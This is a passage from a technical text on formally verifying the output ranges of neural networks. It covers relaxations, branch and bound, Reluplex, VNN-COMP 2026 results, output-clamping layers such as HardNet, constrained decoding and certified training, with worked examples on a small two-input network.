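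One of their tests was HardSigmoid, a version of the sigmoid made of three straight pieces. No earlier DeepPoly rule for it was sound for all inputs, but GPT-5 found a sound one without needing any counterexamples. For activation functions that already had handwritten rules, the generated rules proved robustness for the same share of test images as the handwritten ones.

The automatic check does not work for the ordinary sigmoid or for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, because the solver cannot handle their formulas. Gu and colleagues checked these rules by hand, and their description of the GELU rule contains an error. It takes the interval limits from the two ends of the input range, as if GELU never decreased. But GELU falls from about −0.004 at z = −3 to about −0.17 at z = −0.75 before it rises, so for inputs between −3 and 1 the described rule would give a false lower limit of −0.004.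 The error does not affect the rule's two lines. Gu and colleagues report that the GELU rule certified 94% of the correctly classified digits on one small network, but if their code follows the description, those results are not proofs.

Other tools derive rules without a language model. According to Gu and colleagues, LinSyn (2022) uses optimisation to find tight lines for arbitrary activation functions and confirms them with dReal, a different SMT solver. USTAD (2025) generates families of sound linear rules with adjustable parameters, similar to α in the lower line for ReLU.

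#### Bounds in a proof assistant

George and colleagues built TorchLean to define and verify neural networks in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. Each array's type includes its shape, and TorchLean uses the same definition of a network to run it, train it and bound its output. It implements interval rules and CROWN-style relaxations, and can also check certificates, which are records of proofs found by other verifiers.

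Checking a certificate is easier than finding one. For a bound from α-CROWN, for example, the checker only has to confirm that each α lies between 0 and 1, that the lines enclose their activation functions, and that the substitutions are correct. It does not have to repeat or rely on the search for good α values. George and colleagues treat the fast GPU code that TorchLean can call to run a network as an unverified external component, so these guarantees do not cover it.

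## Settling a bound exactly by case analysis

A linear relaxation gives N a maximum of 3 because it replaces the corner of each ReLU with a sloping line. At the input (1, 0), for example, both ReLUs return 1, but their upper lines allow 1.5 each. The verifier needs such a line only while the neuron's input could be on either side of the corner. A complete method treats the two sides as separate cases, one where the ReLU returns 0 and one where it returns its input unchanged. It keeps splitting, one neuron at a time, until it has settled every case.

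### Network N in three cases

Suppose the verifier splits first on the sign of x1 + x2. If x1 + x2 ≤ 0, the first ReLU returns 0. The verifier keeps the upper line for the second one and gets

y ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 ≤ 2

If x1 + x2 ≥ 0, the first ReLU returns x1 + x2, and the bound is

y ≤ (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 ≤ 3

This is no better than before, since x1 = x2 = 1 still gives 3. The verifier therefore splits this half again, on the sign of x1 − x2:

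- If x1 − x2 ≤ 0, the second ReLU returns 0, so y = x1 + x2 ≤ 2.
- If x1 − x2 ≥ 0, both ReLUs return their inputs, so y = (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1 ≤ 2.

Every input in the square belongs to at least one of the three final cases, so y never exceeds 2. The interval rules have already proved that y is never negative. N's output therefore stays between 0 and 2, within the declared range of 0 to 2.5, so the type check passes.

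The last case still needs backward substitution, because plain intervals would again give 4.

The same procedure refutes the type for M, which has the extra term 2 · ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). In the case where all three of its ReLUs return their inputs, M computes 4·x1 + 2·x2 − 2, which has a maximum of 4 at (1, 1). That point satisfies the conditions of the case, so M does output 4 there, and the verifier can return the point as a counterexample.

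### Branch and bound

Branch and bound applies this procedure to networks of any size. The verifier bounds the output of each case with a relaxation and closes the case if the bound is within the declared limit. Otherwise, it looks for a counterexample among the inputs of that case, and if it finds none, it splits on an unstable neuron. The search must end, because fixing every ReLU leaves an affine function with linear conditions on the inputs, and linear programming finds that function's exact maximum. With k unstable neurons there can be 2^k such cases. N has four of them, but the search needed only three cases because one bound was within the limit before the second split.

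α,β-CROWN, a verifier developed mainly at the University of Illinois, runs this search on a GPU, with many cases in parallel. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, reproduce its developers' description. The α part is the search for good lower lines described earlier. The β part makes use of the conditions that define a case. In N's last case y = 2·x1, and if the verifier only inserts the limits of x1, the minimum is −2. But this case contains only inputs with x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0. Subtracting non-negative multiples of these quantities can only lower the expression, so

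y ≥ 2·x1 − β1(x1 + x2) − β2(x1 − x2)

With β1 = β2 = 1, the right-hand side is 0, the true minimum. Any non-negative β values give a sound bound, so the verifier can adjust them by gradient steps along with the α values.

Two further techniques reduce the number of splits. The first adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities between neurons that hold for every input. The earlier relation h1 + h2 ≤ 2 between N's hidden values is a cutting plane that would make splitting unnecessary. α,β-CROWN searches for useful cutting planes automatically. Since 2025 it has also used the second technique, which removes parts of the input set using the conditions of each case. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) quotes the developers' claim that this second technique can reduce total running time by more than half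 on one family of control problems.

#### Splitting the inputs instead

A verifier can also split the input set and leave the neurons alone. If it cuts N's square at x1 = 0 and x1 = 0.5, each ReLU has a narrower input range in each strip, so its upper line is closer to the graph:

| Range of x1 | Bound on y |
|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | about 1.33 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2.4 |

All three are below 2.5, so this also proves the type. The method works for sigmoids and other curved activation functions too, and it suits networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, which has five.

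Input splitting can fail when the declared limit leaves no margin. If N's declared limit were exactly 2, any rectangle with a corner at (1, 1), however small, would contain inputs on both sides of the line x1 = x2. The second ReLU would therefore remain unstable, and the computed bound would stay above 2. Splitting on the neurons instead proves the limit of 2 in three cases.

### Mixed-integer programming

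Existing optimisation software can do the case analysis if someone writes the network as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) gives an encoding by Lomuscio and Maganti. For h = ReLU(z), it uses a variable t that must be 0 or 1, and a constant C at least as large as |z| can become:

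h ≥ z

h ≤ z + C·t

h ≥ 0

h ≤ C·(1 − t)

If t = 0, the first two inequalities force h = z. If t = 1, the last two force h = 0, and the first then requires z ≤ 0. Only unstable neurons need a t, because the others have a known linear formula.

The solver starts by letting every t take any value between 0 and 1. Adding the second and fourth inequalities then gives h ≤ z/2 + C/2. For N, where C can be 2, this is the upper line z/2 + 1 from the relaxation, and the solver's first bound is again 3. The solver then sets one t first to 0 and then to 1, which gives the same cases as before.

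The choice of C affects the solver's first bound on N. With C = 100, the encoding is still correct, but that bound is 101. Tight ranges for the hidden neurons therefore help the solver. Each neuron can use −l in place of C in the second inequality and u in the fourth, where l and u are the lower and upper limits on z. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN computes tight ranges by bound propagation and passes the program to a commercial solver.

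### Reluplex and Marabou

Reluplex delays splitting as long as possible. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming that starts with values that may break some limits and repairs them one at a time. Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and also lets them temporarily violate the ReLU function.

*Reluplex* illustrates this with a network that adds ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). The question is whether an input between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. All values start at 0:

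1. The output is too low, so the algorithm raises it to 0.5.
2. The output must equal the sum of the hidden values, so it raises the first hidden value to 0.5.
3. That neuron's input is still 0, which contradicts the ReLU, so it raises the input to 0.5.
4. This forces x = 0.5 and gives the second neuron an input of −0.5, for which 0 is the right output.

All the conditions now hold, so the algorithm has its answer without splitting any neurons. It splits a neuron only after repairing that neuron five times. When the algorithm reaches a contradiction, it identifies which split caused the contradiction. If the fifth of eight nested splits was responsible, it can undo the three later ones at once. NeuralSAT, a more recent verifier, combines this kind of conflict analysis with bounds from relaxations.

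#### The first ACAS Xu results

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers, so checking every combination of active and inactive ReLUs would take 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90. Before Reluplex, dedicated tools had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with general solvers on eight simple questions of the form "can this output reach c?", all of which had the answer yes. The limit was four hours per question. Neither CVC4 nor Z3, the solver that F* used for its neuron, answered any. Two other SMT solvers answered two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, answered three in about a second each but ran out of time whenever it had to split a question into cases. Reluplex answered all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds.

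The ten ACAS Xu properties took much longer. Reluplex proved Property 1, the upper limit on the clear-of-conflict score, for 41 of the 45 networks in an average of 2.7 hours each, and timed out on the other four. Property 3, which covers a much smaller input set, took about 11 minutes per network on 42 networks. Property 6 took 50 hours on one network, and Reluplex timed out on Property 7.

The proof of Property 1 needed about 1.5 million splits over the 41 networks, a tiny fraction of the number theoretically possible. Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting about 10% of the ReLUs, tighter bounds fixed the rest.

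Marabou (2019), the successor to Reluplex, also combines simplex with case splits and extends the method to other piecewise-linear activation functions.

### Sherlock: computing the range itself

Sherlock, Dutta and colleagues' tool for output range analysis, suits a programmer who wants to know what output type to declare. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes how it alternates between a fast local search and a slow global one. The local search starts from a sampled input and climbs to the highest output within the current linear piece of the network. The global search then uses a mixed-integer solver to look for any input whose output exceeds this value by at least a chosen step, ε. If one exists, it lies in another linear piece, and the local search continues from there.

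On N with ε = 0.1, the search could start at (−0.5, 0.2), where both ReLUs return 0. The function is flat there, so the local search is stuck at 0. The solver then looks for an input where N returns at least 0.1 and finds, say, (0.1, 0.6), where N returns 0.7. In that piece y = x1 + x2, so the local search climbs to (1, 1), where N returns 2. The solver then looks for an input where N returns at least 2.1, and there is none.

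N's maximum must therefore lie between 2 and 2.1, so the declared limit of 2.5 holds. A second, downward search finds the minimum. The final "there is none" requires a full case analysis, but the local steps reduce how often the solver has to run. Dutta and colleagues listed faster alternatives to that solver and activation functions other than ReLU as future work.

### What current verifiers can settle

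VNN-COMP, an annual competition, runs all entered tools on hardware of equal cost and sets a time limit for each *instance*, which is one network with one requirement. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, scores nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The 2025 competition had 16 benchmarks in its main track, and α,β-CROWN won ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, a French verifier based on zonotopes. The 2026 competition, whose organisers presented the results in July, had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN won again and solved 3,164 of them (94%), proving 1,982 requirements and refuting 1,182. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with an AI coding assistant, solved 92%. PyRAT solved 79% and NeuralSAT 78%.

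The total makes the tools look somewhat better than they are, because nearly a third of the instances come from one benchmark of very small language classifiers. The next table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks. Where Ladner and colleagues list only a total time for a benchmark, the limit in the table is an average.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
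|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 10 min | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 6 min | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
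| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, binary networks | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |

α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances, including Property 7, in under two minutes per instance. α,β-CROWN needed less than three seconds for many of them. Part of the improvement since 2017 comes from GPUs.

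Several benchmarks have requirements that are output bounds a range type can express. The lattice networks have one output, and the requirement compares it with a fixed number. For the aircraft-parts networks, some requirements are that the predicted remaining life lies in an expected range when the inputs lie in given ranges. LinearizeNN requires a taxiing controller's output to stay within a fixed distance of a linear function of its inputs. This requirement is a dependent refinement. For each of these three benchmarks, at least five tools solved every instance.

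A network's size alone doesn't determine how hard its bounds are to settle. α,β-CROWN settled every VGG-16 instance, some of which let only one pixel vary, but left more than a third of the instances unsettled for transformers with under 80,000 parameters.

#### How much the case analysis contributes

Results from one entrant, SuperSimple, help estimate what splitting adds, because it searches for counterexamples, tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and then stops without splitting. It proved 544 requirements, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. On ACAS Xu it managed 54 of the 139 proofs, but on a benchmark of malware classifiers it proved 120 out of 121, so a relaxation is worth trying first. It proved none on CIFAR-100, but that comparison is unfair because the benchmark's proposers had removed every instance that CROWN could already prove.

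Someone verifying a new network may get worse results than the competition winners did, because entrants can tune their tools for each benchmark. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed or helped propose seven of the 24 benchmarks.

#### Wrong answers

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect:

| Tool | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
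| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

These counts include both false proofs and missing or invalid counterexamples, which are less dangerous. Agate's developer blames its errors on a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. Of NeuralSAT's 94 errors, 86 came from the sentence classifiers.

The competition can miss false proofs because the right answer to most instances is unknown. If one tool claims a proof and no other tool produces a valid counterexample, the proof counts as correct. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and reports that a bound holds if it finds no violation. Its developer acknowledges that this method is unsound. On a benchmark of image generators, SobolBox still received credit for nine proofs, while the best verifiers proved eight.

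ACT's result on the vision transformers should also be read with caution. ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. The result may be genuine, but the benchmark's proposers had removed most instances with counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound tools. Two other benchmarks test for unsoundness directly. One encodes logic puzzles with known answers, and the other contains counterexamples that ordinary searches rarely find.

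### What to do with each answer

A proof covers the input set and the limits in the query, so those are the first things to check, including that the input set isn't empty. The next is whether a result of "holds" means the bound was proved. NNV and n2v, two verifiers from Vanderbilt University, can fall back on a statistical method for large networks, and its guarantees are only probabilistic. For an important bound, it makes sense to run a second verifier that uses a different method. Even a sound algorithm can have an unsound implementation. Reluplex, for example, used floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues stated that their safeguards against rounding error did not guarantee soundness.

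A refutation is easier to check than a proof, because one can run the counterexample through the deployed network and see whether the output breaks the limit. If it does, the bound is false, even if the verifier has bugs. If the output is just within the limit, rounding probably explains the discrepancy. The 2026 competition gave full points for a counterexample that missed the required output by up to 0.0001, but did not count it as invalidating another tool's proof. On a cruise-control benchmark with 50 instances, α,β-CROWN got credit for 34 proofs and Vibecheck for 17 counterexamples, so both tools got credit for opposite answers on at least one instance. Setting the declared limit slightly above the true maximum avoids such disputes.

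Once the counterexample is confirmed, someone has to decide whether that input can occur. If it can, either the network has to change or the limit was stricter than the application needs. If it can't, as with a yes-or-no input that has the value 0.97, the input set was too wide.

A timeout leaves the question open, and waiting longer often doesn't help. In the worst case each further unstable neuron doubles the number of cases, so ten times as long covers only about three more neurons. It is usually better to make the problem easier:

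- Ask for the best bound so far. The largest bound among the unfinished cases is still sound, and it may be good enough for the program. After its first split, N's search could already guarantee 3.
- Try another tool. On the traffic-sign networks, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples, Vibecheck 22 and PyRAT one.
- Divide the input set and verify the parts separately. Each part that succeeds has a proved bound, and the parts that fail show where the difficulty lies.

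#### Finding the inputs that break the bound

A single counterexample does not show how widely the bound fails. The preimage of the forbidden outputs is the set of all inputs that produce one of them. If a verifier can enclose this preimage, the bound holds for every input outside the enclosure.

For M, the inputs with outputs above 2.5 form a small region around the corner (1, 1). Its edges follow from the linear formulas for M's cases: the region lies above x1 + x2 = 1.5 where x2 ≥ x1, and above 4·x1 + 2·x2 = 4.5 where x1 ≥ x2. Every point in it has x1 + x2 > 1.25. M therefore meets the output type if its input type gains one condition:

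{(x1, x2) : −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1.25}

This keeps about 93% of the square. Intervals alone would keep less. Lowering the limit on x1 to 0.5 also excludes every violation but keeps only 75%.

INVPROP, from *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023), computes such conditions for larger networks. It bounds linear expressions in the inputs, here x1 + x2, over the inputs whose outputs fall in the forbidden range. In one test, it enclosed the states from which a simple moving system would reach an obstacle within ten steps. The enclosure took 18 seconds to compute and was about 1.5 times as large as the true region, as estimated from a million samples. An earlier method took 43 seconds and produced an enclosure about 4,000 times too large. INVPROP also ran on a network with 167,000 neurons and on inputs with 8,112 dimensions.

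Exact preimages are harder to compute than a yes-or-no answer, and *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) argues that this fundamentally limits how far provable methods can scale. Its alternative, RF-ProVe, trains randomised decision trees on sampled inputs to propose regions where the output requirement holds, then refines those regions with more samples. It gives a statistical guarantee about how much of each region satisfies the requirement. A region found this way can suggest a new input type, but a sound verifier still has to prove the bound over that region.

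Narrowing the input set also moves work to the caller. With the extra condition on M, any code that calls the network must either prove that x1 + x2 ≤ 1.25 or test it at run time and have a fallback for when the test fails.

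## Changing a network that fails its range

If a verifier disproves an output bound or can't determine whether it holds, developers can change the network. They can add a final step that forces every output into the range, which guarantees the bound whatever the weights are, or they can retrain the network so that a verifier can prove the bound. Retraining usually reduces accuracy and doesn't always succeed, but it also works for requirements such as robustness, which a simple final step can't enforce.

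### Forcing the range at the output

A clamp for the range 0 to 2.5 replaces every output below 0 with 0 and every output above 2.5 with 2.5, and leaves all other outputs unchanged. M, the faulty variant of N, returns 4 at (1, 1), so a clamped M returns 2.5 there.

Another option is a scaled sigmoid, 2.5 · σ(z), which lies between 0 and 2.5 for every z. *HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) lists three standard components that already enforce a constraint, namely the sigmoid, softmax, and ReLU, which keeps outputs non-negative.

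A scaled sigmoid changes every output, including the valid ones. Applied to N as it stands, it would turn an output of 0 into 1.25 and an output of 2 into about 2.2. Developers therefore have to add it before training, so that the weights can adapt, whereas they can add a clamp to a finished network. A sigmoid is also a poor choice for rainfall, which is often exactly 0, because in exact arithmetic it never returns 0.

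#### Two ways to write a clamp

Developers can build a clamp from ReLUs, for example by subtraction or by nesting:

ReLU(y) − ReLU(y − 2.5)

2.5 − ReLU(2.5 − ReLU(y))

Both formulas equal the clamp for every real number y, but an interval checker gives them different ranges. Suppose y lies between 0 and 4, the range that the interval rules give for N:

| Subtraction | Range | Nesting | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
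| ReLU(y) | 0 to 4 | ReLU(y) | 0 to 4 |
| y − 2.5 | −2.5 to 1.5 | 2.5 − ReLU(y) | −1.5 to 2.5 |
| ReLU(y − 2.5) | 0 to 1.5 | ReLU(2.5 − ReLU(y)) | 0 to 2.5 |
| Result | −1.5 to 4 | Result | 0 to 2.5 |

The subtraction uses y twice, so the intervals lose precision as they did in N's output layer. The first term is 4 only when y = 4, but the second term is 0 only when y is at most 2.5. The nested formula uses y once, and the checker can prove the formula's range no matter how wide the range of y is.

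A linear relaxation can also prove the upper limit for the subtraction, but only with the right lower line for the second ReLU. With α = 1, the bound is y − (y − 2.5) = 2.5. CROWN's standard rule sets α = 0 here because 2.5 is greater than 1.5, and the bound stays at 4.

Rounding is another reason to prefer nesting. In 32-bit floats, the subtraction returns 4 when y is 33,554,436, because the computer rounds y − 2.5 to 33,554,432.

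### Limits that depend on the input

A clamp's limits can also be functions of the input. If the network returns f(x) and the permitted range runs from l(x) to u(x), the corrected output is

f(x) + ReLU(l(x) − f(x)) − ReLU(f(x) − u(x))

In the earlier crosswind example, a car at s = 1 with p = 0 needs a change in sideways velocity between −3.25 and −0.75. If the network returns 0, the formula returns −0.75. The property excludes both endpoints, so a designer would use slightly narrower limits in the formula.

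HardNet extends this formula to several outputs with linear constraints between them. Each row of a matrix A describes one constraint, and the final layer computes

f(x) + A⁺ · (ReLU(l − A · f(x)) − ReLU(A · f(x) − u))

The ReLUs measure how far each constraint is from being met, and A⁺, the pseudoinverse of A, converts those amounts into changes to the outputs. A, l and u can all depend on x.

Suppose a weather model forecasts 5 mm of convective rain and 3 mm of total rain. The constraints are that convective rain is at least 0 and that total rain minus convective rain is at least 0. The forecast meets the first constraint and misses the second by 2 mm. HardNet moves each value that breaks its constraint exactly to the limit and leaves the other constrained values unchanged, so it returns 5 mm for both convective and total rain. The nearest permitted forecast is 4 mm for both.

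Min and Azizan prove that the result always satisfies the constraints if every input has at least one permitted output and the rows of A are linearly independent. The second condition means that A can't have more rows than the network has outputs. They also prove that if the underlying networks can approximate any continuous function, then networks with the added layer can approximate any continuous function that obeys the constraints.

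In one experiment, networks were trained on 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2 and tested from −2 to 2. HardNet never broke the constraints, and its mean squared error was 0.16, compared with 1.85 for a plain network. The constraints helped most outside the training region.

#### More constraints than outputs

Capping total rain at 50 mm would give the weather example three constraint rows but only two outputs. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that HardNet can then return a forbidden output. For a forecast of 60 mm convective and 55 mm total rain, HardNet's formula with a general pseudoinverse gives about 56.7 mm and 53.3 mm, so convective rain still exceeds total rain and total rain still exceeds the cap.

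CAffNet handles any number of linear constraints by trying combinations of them. For each combination, it computes a point at which those constraints hold with equality. It discards the points that break any other constraint and returns the remaining one closest to the original output. Without CAffNet's extra learned term, three of the six combinations in the weather example give permitted points: (0, 0), (0, 50) and (50, 50). CAffNet would return (50, 50). When the constraints in a combination don't determine a single point, the learned term can be trained to give a better one. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of constraints.

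Guarantees are harder to obtain when the permitted set has curved edges. *Pinet* (2025) projects outputs onto convex sets with an iterative solver. *HardNet++* (2026) also corrects outputs repeatedly, but handles non-linear constraints, and proves that the output approaches the permitted set under certain assumptions about the constraints. But after a fixed number of steps, the output may still lie slightly outside the set, so a declared range needs a margin or a final check.

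### Numbers written by a language model

A language model writes text one token (a short piece of text, such as a word or a digit) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible token. In constrained decoding, an ordinary program sets the probability to zero for every token that would break a required format, then rescales the rest. The format often comes from a JSON schema, which describes structured data and can set a minimum and maximum for a number.

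If the answer must be a number from 0.0 to 2.5 with one decimal place, and each character is one token, the program allows only 0, 1 or 2 at the start, then a decimal point. After "0." or "1." it allows any digit, but after "2." it allows only 0 to 5. Every completed answer is therefore in range, with no need to analyse the model's weights. Some tools enforce a schema's structure but not its numeric limits, so developers need to check which limits their tool supports.

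Constrained decoding doesn't return the nearest permitted number, as a clamp does. If the model's probabilities for the first digit are 90% for 7, 6% for 1, 3% for 2 and 1% for 0, then removing the 7 raises the probability of 1 to 60%. The model may then write 1.3 where it would otherwise have written 7.3, which a clamp would have changed to 2.5.

### Wrong answers inside the range

The main objection to all these layers is that an output can be in range and still be wrong. If the right output at (1, 1) is 2, clamping M's output from 4 to 2.5 reduces the error but doesn't remove it.

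A clamp can also conceal a fault. Ada's run-time check would catch M's output of 4, but the clamp changes it to 2.5, which passes. The rest of the program then can't distinguish a raw output of 2.6 from one of 400 caused by a broken sensor. Developers can still detect these faults by testing the raw output before clamping it and recording every violation.

For some outputs, however, the limit itself is the safety requirement. If turning a steering mechanism beyond 30 degrees would break it, a clamp at 30 degrees protects the mechanism even when the network outputs a bad angle. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (Schneider and Kuhn, 2026) gives actuator limits in robotics as an example of a hard constraint.

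A limit that varies with the situation can protect more than the mechanism. Min and Azizan used HardNet to steer a simulated vehicle around two obstacles. For each obstacle, a function h is positive at a safe distance and zero at the edge of the safe region. The constraint keeps h from falling faster than a fixed multiple of its current value. The permitted rate shrinks to zero as h does, so h can't become negative. This gives a linear limit on the steering and speed commands, which HardNet enforces at every step. In their tests, HardNet never broke the constraints, and its routes scored an average of 519, where lower is better, compared with 948 for a standard safe controller. If the equations of motion are accurate and the controller reacts quickly enough, even a badly trained network would avoid the obstacles.

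#### When a clamp stops learning

A clamp can interfere with training. Training adjusts each weight according to the gradient, the rate at which the error changes with that weight. Suppose the raw output is 4, the clamp returns 2.5, and the right answer is 2. Lowering the raw output to 3.9 still gives 2.5, so the gradient is zero and training on this example doesn't change the weights. Schneider and Kuhn describe the same problem, gradient saturation, for projections in general, because projections send many forbidden outputs to the same point on the boundary. A scaled sigmoid's gradient never reaches zero in exact arithmetic, but it can become tiny. The slope of 2.5 · σ(z) falls from 0.625 at z = 0 to about 0.0001 at z = 10.

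Their alternative pulls every output towards a fixed point inside the permitted set. For the range 0 to 2.5 with the fixed point at 1.25, the layer returns

1.25 + r · (q − 1.25)

where q is the clamped output and r is a factor below 1 that rises as the raw output moves away from 1.25. With one suitable choice of r, raw outputs of 4 and 6 become about 2.37 and 2.45. Different raw outputs always give different results, so the gradient doesn't vanish completely. The drawbacks are that the layer also changes outputs that were already valid and never returns exactly 0 or 2.5.

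Developers can avoid saturation by adding the clamp only after training, but training then can't adjust the weights to account for it. Zhao and colleagues warn that the corrected outputs may not be the best of the permitted outputs.

### Training a network to pass the check

Certified training includes the verifier's bounds in the training error, or loss. For a range, the loss can include a penalty on the lower and upper limits, l and u, that the interval rules compute for the whole input set:

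ReLU(0 − l) + ReLU(u − 2.5)

For N, l is 0 and u is 4, so the penalty is 1.5. Training can remove it by shrinking the weights on x2 from 1 and −1 to 0.25 and −0.25. Each hidden neuron's input then lies between −1.25 and 1.25, and the interval rules give an output range of 0 to 2.5, which proves that N has the required type.

But the new network is a different function. At (0, 1), N returns 1 and the new network returns 0.25. If N's answers were correct, changing the network to get a proof has made it less accurate, even though N already satisfied the type. In practice, training minimises the ordinary error and the penalty together, which favours changes that reduce accuracy least.

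Most research on certified training concerns robust image classifiers. There the ideal loss is the worst-case loss, the largest loss that any permitted change to the image can cause. Computing it exactly is as hard as verifying the network, so researchers replace it with an upper bound. Suppose the right label is "cat", and for some set of changes the interval rules put the cat score between 2 and 6 and the dog score between 1 and 3. The interval loss uses the most pessimistic combination, a cat score of 2 and a dog score of 3:

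log(1 + e^(3 − 2)) ≈ 1.31

If the actual scores on the unchanged image are 4 and 2, the ordinary loss is only about 0.13.

#### Why loose bounds can train better

De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* that the loosest relaxations have produced better networks, because they change more smoothly as the weights change. Tighter bounds should give a more accurate loss, but a tighter method can make the loss jump, and gradient descent works poorly on a loss with jumps. For N, for example, CROWN's rule for lower lines sets α = 1 and gives a lower bound of −2. If the biases of both hidden neurons dropped from 0 to −0.001, the rule would switch to α = 0 and the bound would jump to 0.

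Training also changes how loose the interval bounds are. N has a true maximum of 2 and an interval maximum of 4. Retraining leaves the true maximum at 2 but lowers the interval maximum to 2.5. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites a similar finding by Mao and colleagues for larger networks, that interval training makes the bounds tighter as they pass through the layers but training with other relaxations doesn't.

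#### Mixing bounds with attacks

Pure interval training restricts the weights so much that accuracy suffers. Adversarial training searches for a harmful change to each image and trains on the changed image, whose loss is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. The resulting networks are accurate and resist known attacks, but verifiers can rarely prove anything about them.

Newer methods combine the two approaches. SABR computes intervals only for a small box around the harmful image that the search found. The intervals are much tighter, but the box leaves out most of the permitted changes. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of both losses:

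(1 − w) · adversarial loss + w · interval loss

These mixed losses can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low value doesn't prove that the network stays within its range. A verifier such as α,β-CROWN has to check the network after training.

Two methods from 2026 also train the new network to imitate an adversarially trained network, called the teacher. De Palma's CC-Dist trains it to match the values entering the teacher's last layer. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains it to match its label probabilities on an attacked image to the teacher's on the original image, and uses a separate interval loss to keep the new network verifiable.

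### The cost in accuracy

The standard comparison uses CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. A perturbation size of 2/255 means that every colour value can change by up to 2 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no such change alters the label. Melis and colleagues report these results:

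| Method | Ordinary accuracy, 2/255 | Certified accuracy, 2/255 | Ordinary accuracy, 8/255 | Certified accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval training | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |

At 2/255, AD-CERT's network misclassifies about 21 of every 100 unchanged images. Attacks succeed on another 11, the verifier proves 65 safe, and about 3 remain unsettled. AD-CERT's teacher, which has the same architecture, classifies 88.67% of the images correctly and withstands attacks on 72.41%, but the verifier failed to prove any of the first ten images safe within 1,000 seconds each. Making robustness provable therefore lowers ordinary accuracy by about nine percentage points at 2/255 and about 20 at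 8/255.

The differences between methods are less certain than the table's decimal places might imply. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026), Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos searched automatically for good training settings for four methods. The older ones, including plain interval training, did much better than in earlier publications, and at 8/255 all four performed similarly. *CTBENCH* (2024), the source of the table's first three rows, had also found that newer methods lose much of their advantage when the older ones are well tuned.

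Kaulen and colleagues also criticise choosing settings by how well they perform on the test images, a common practice that CTBENCH followed. When they chose the settings on separate images, the results were always worse, so the published figures are probably too high.

SortNet has the best certified accuracy at 8/255 in Melis and colleagues' comparison, at 40.39%. It doesn't use ReLUs. Its architecture ensures that no output can change by more than the largest change to any input, so part of the guarantee comes from its construction, as with a clamp.

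### Losses derived from a logical specification

A developer can also translate a requirement directly into a loss. For 0 ≤ y ≤ 2.5, one possible translation is

ReLU(0 − y) + ReLU(y − 2.5)

This looks like the interval penalty, but y is the output for a single input, whereas l and u are limits for the whole input set. The bound therefore holds for every input in the set, apart from rounding, if the interval penalty is zero, but only for the training inputs if the translated loss is zero on each of them. For example, M has zero loss on all ten of the earlier sample inputs but a loss of 1.5 at (1, 1).

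Cordeiro and colleagues describe this kind of translation, known as differentiable logic, as the weakest form of property-based training. But it covers many more requirements than certified training, because it can translate formulas with "and", "or" and "implies". Searching for inputs with a high loss can make the training more thorough but may still miss violations.

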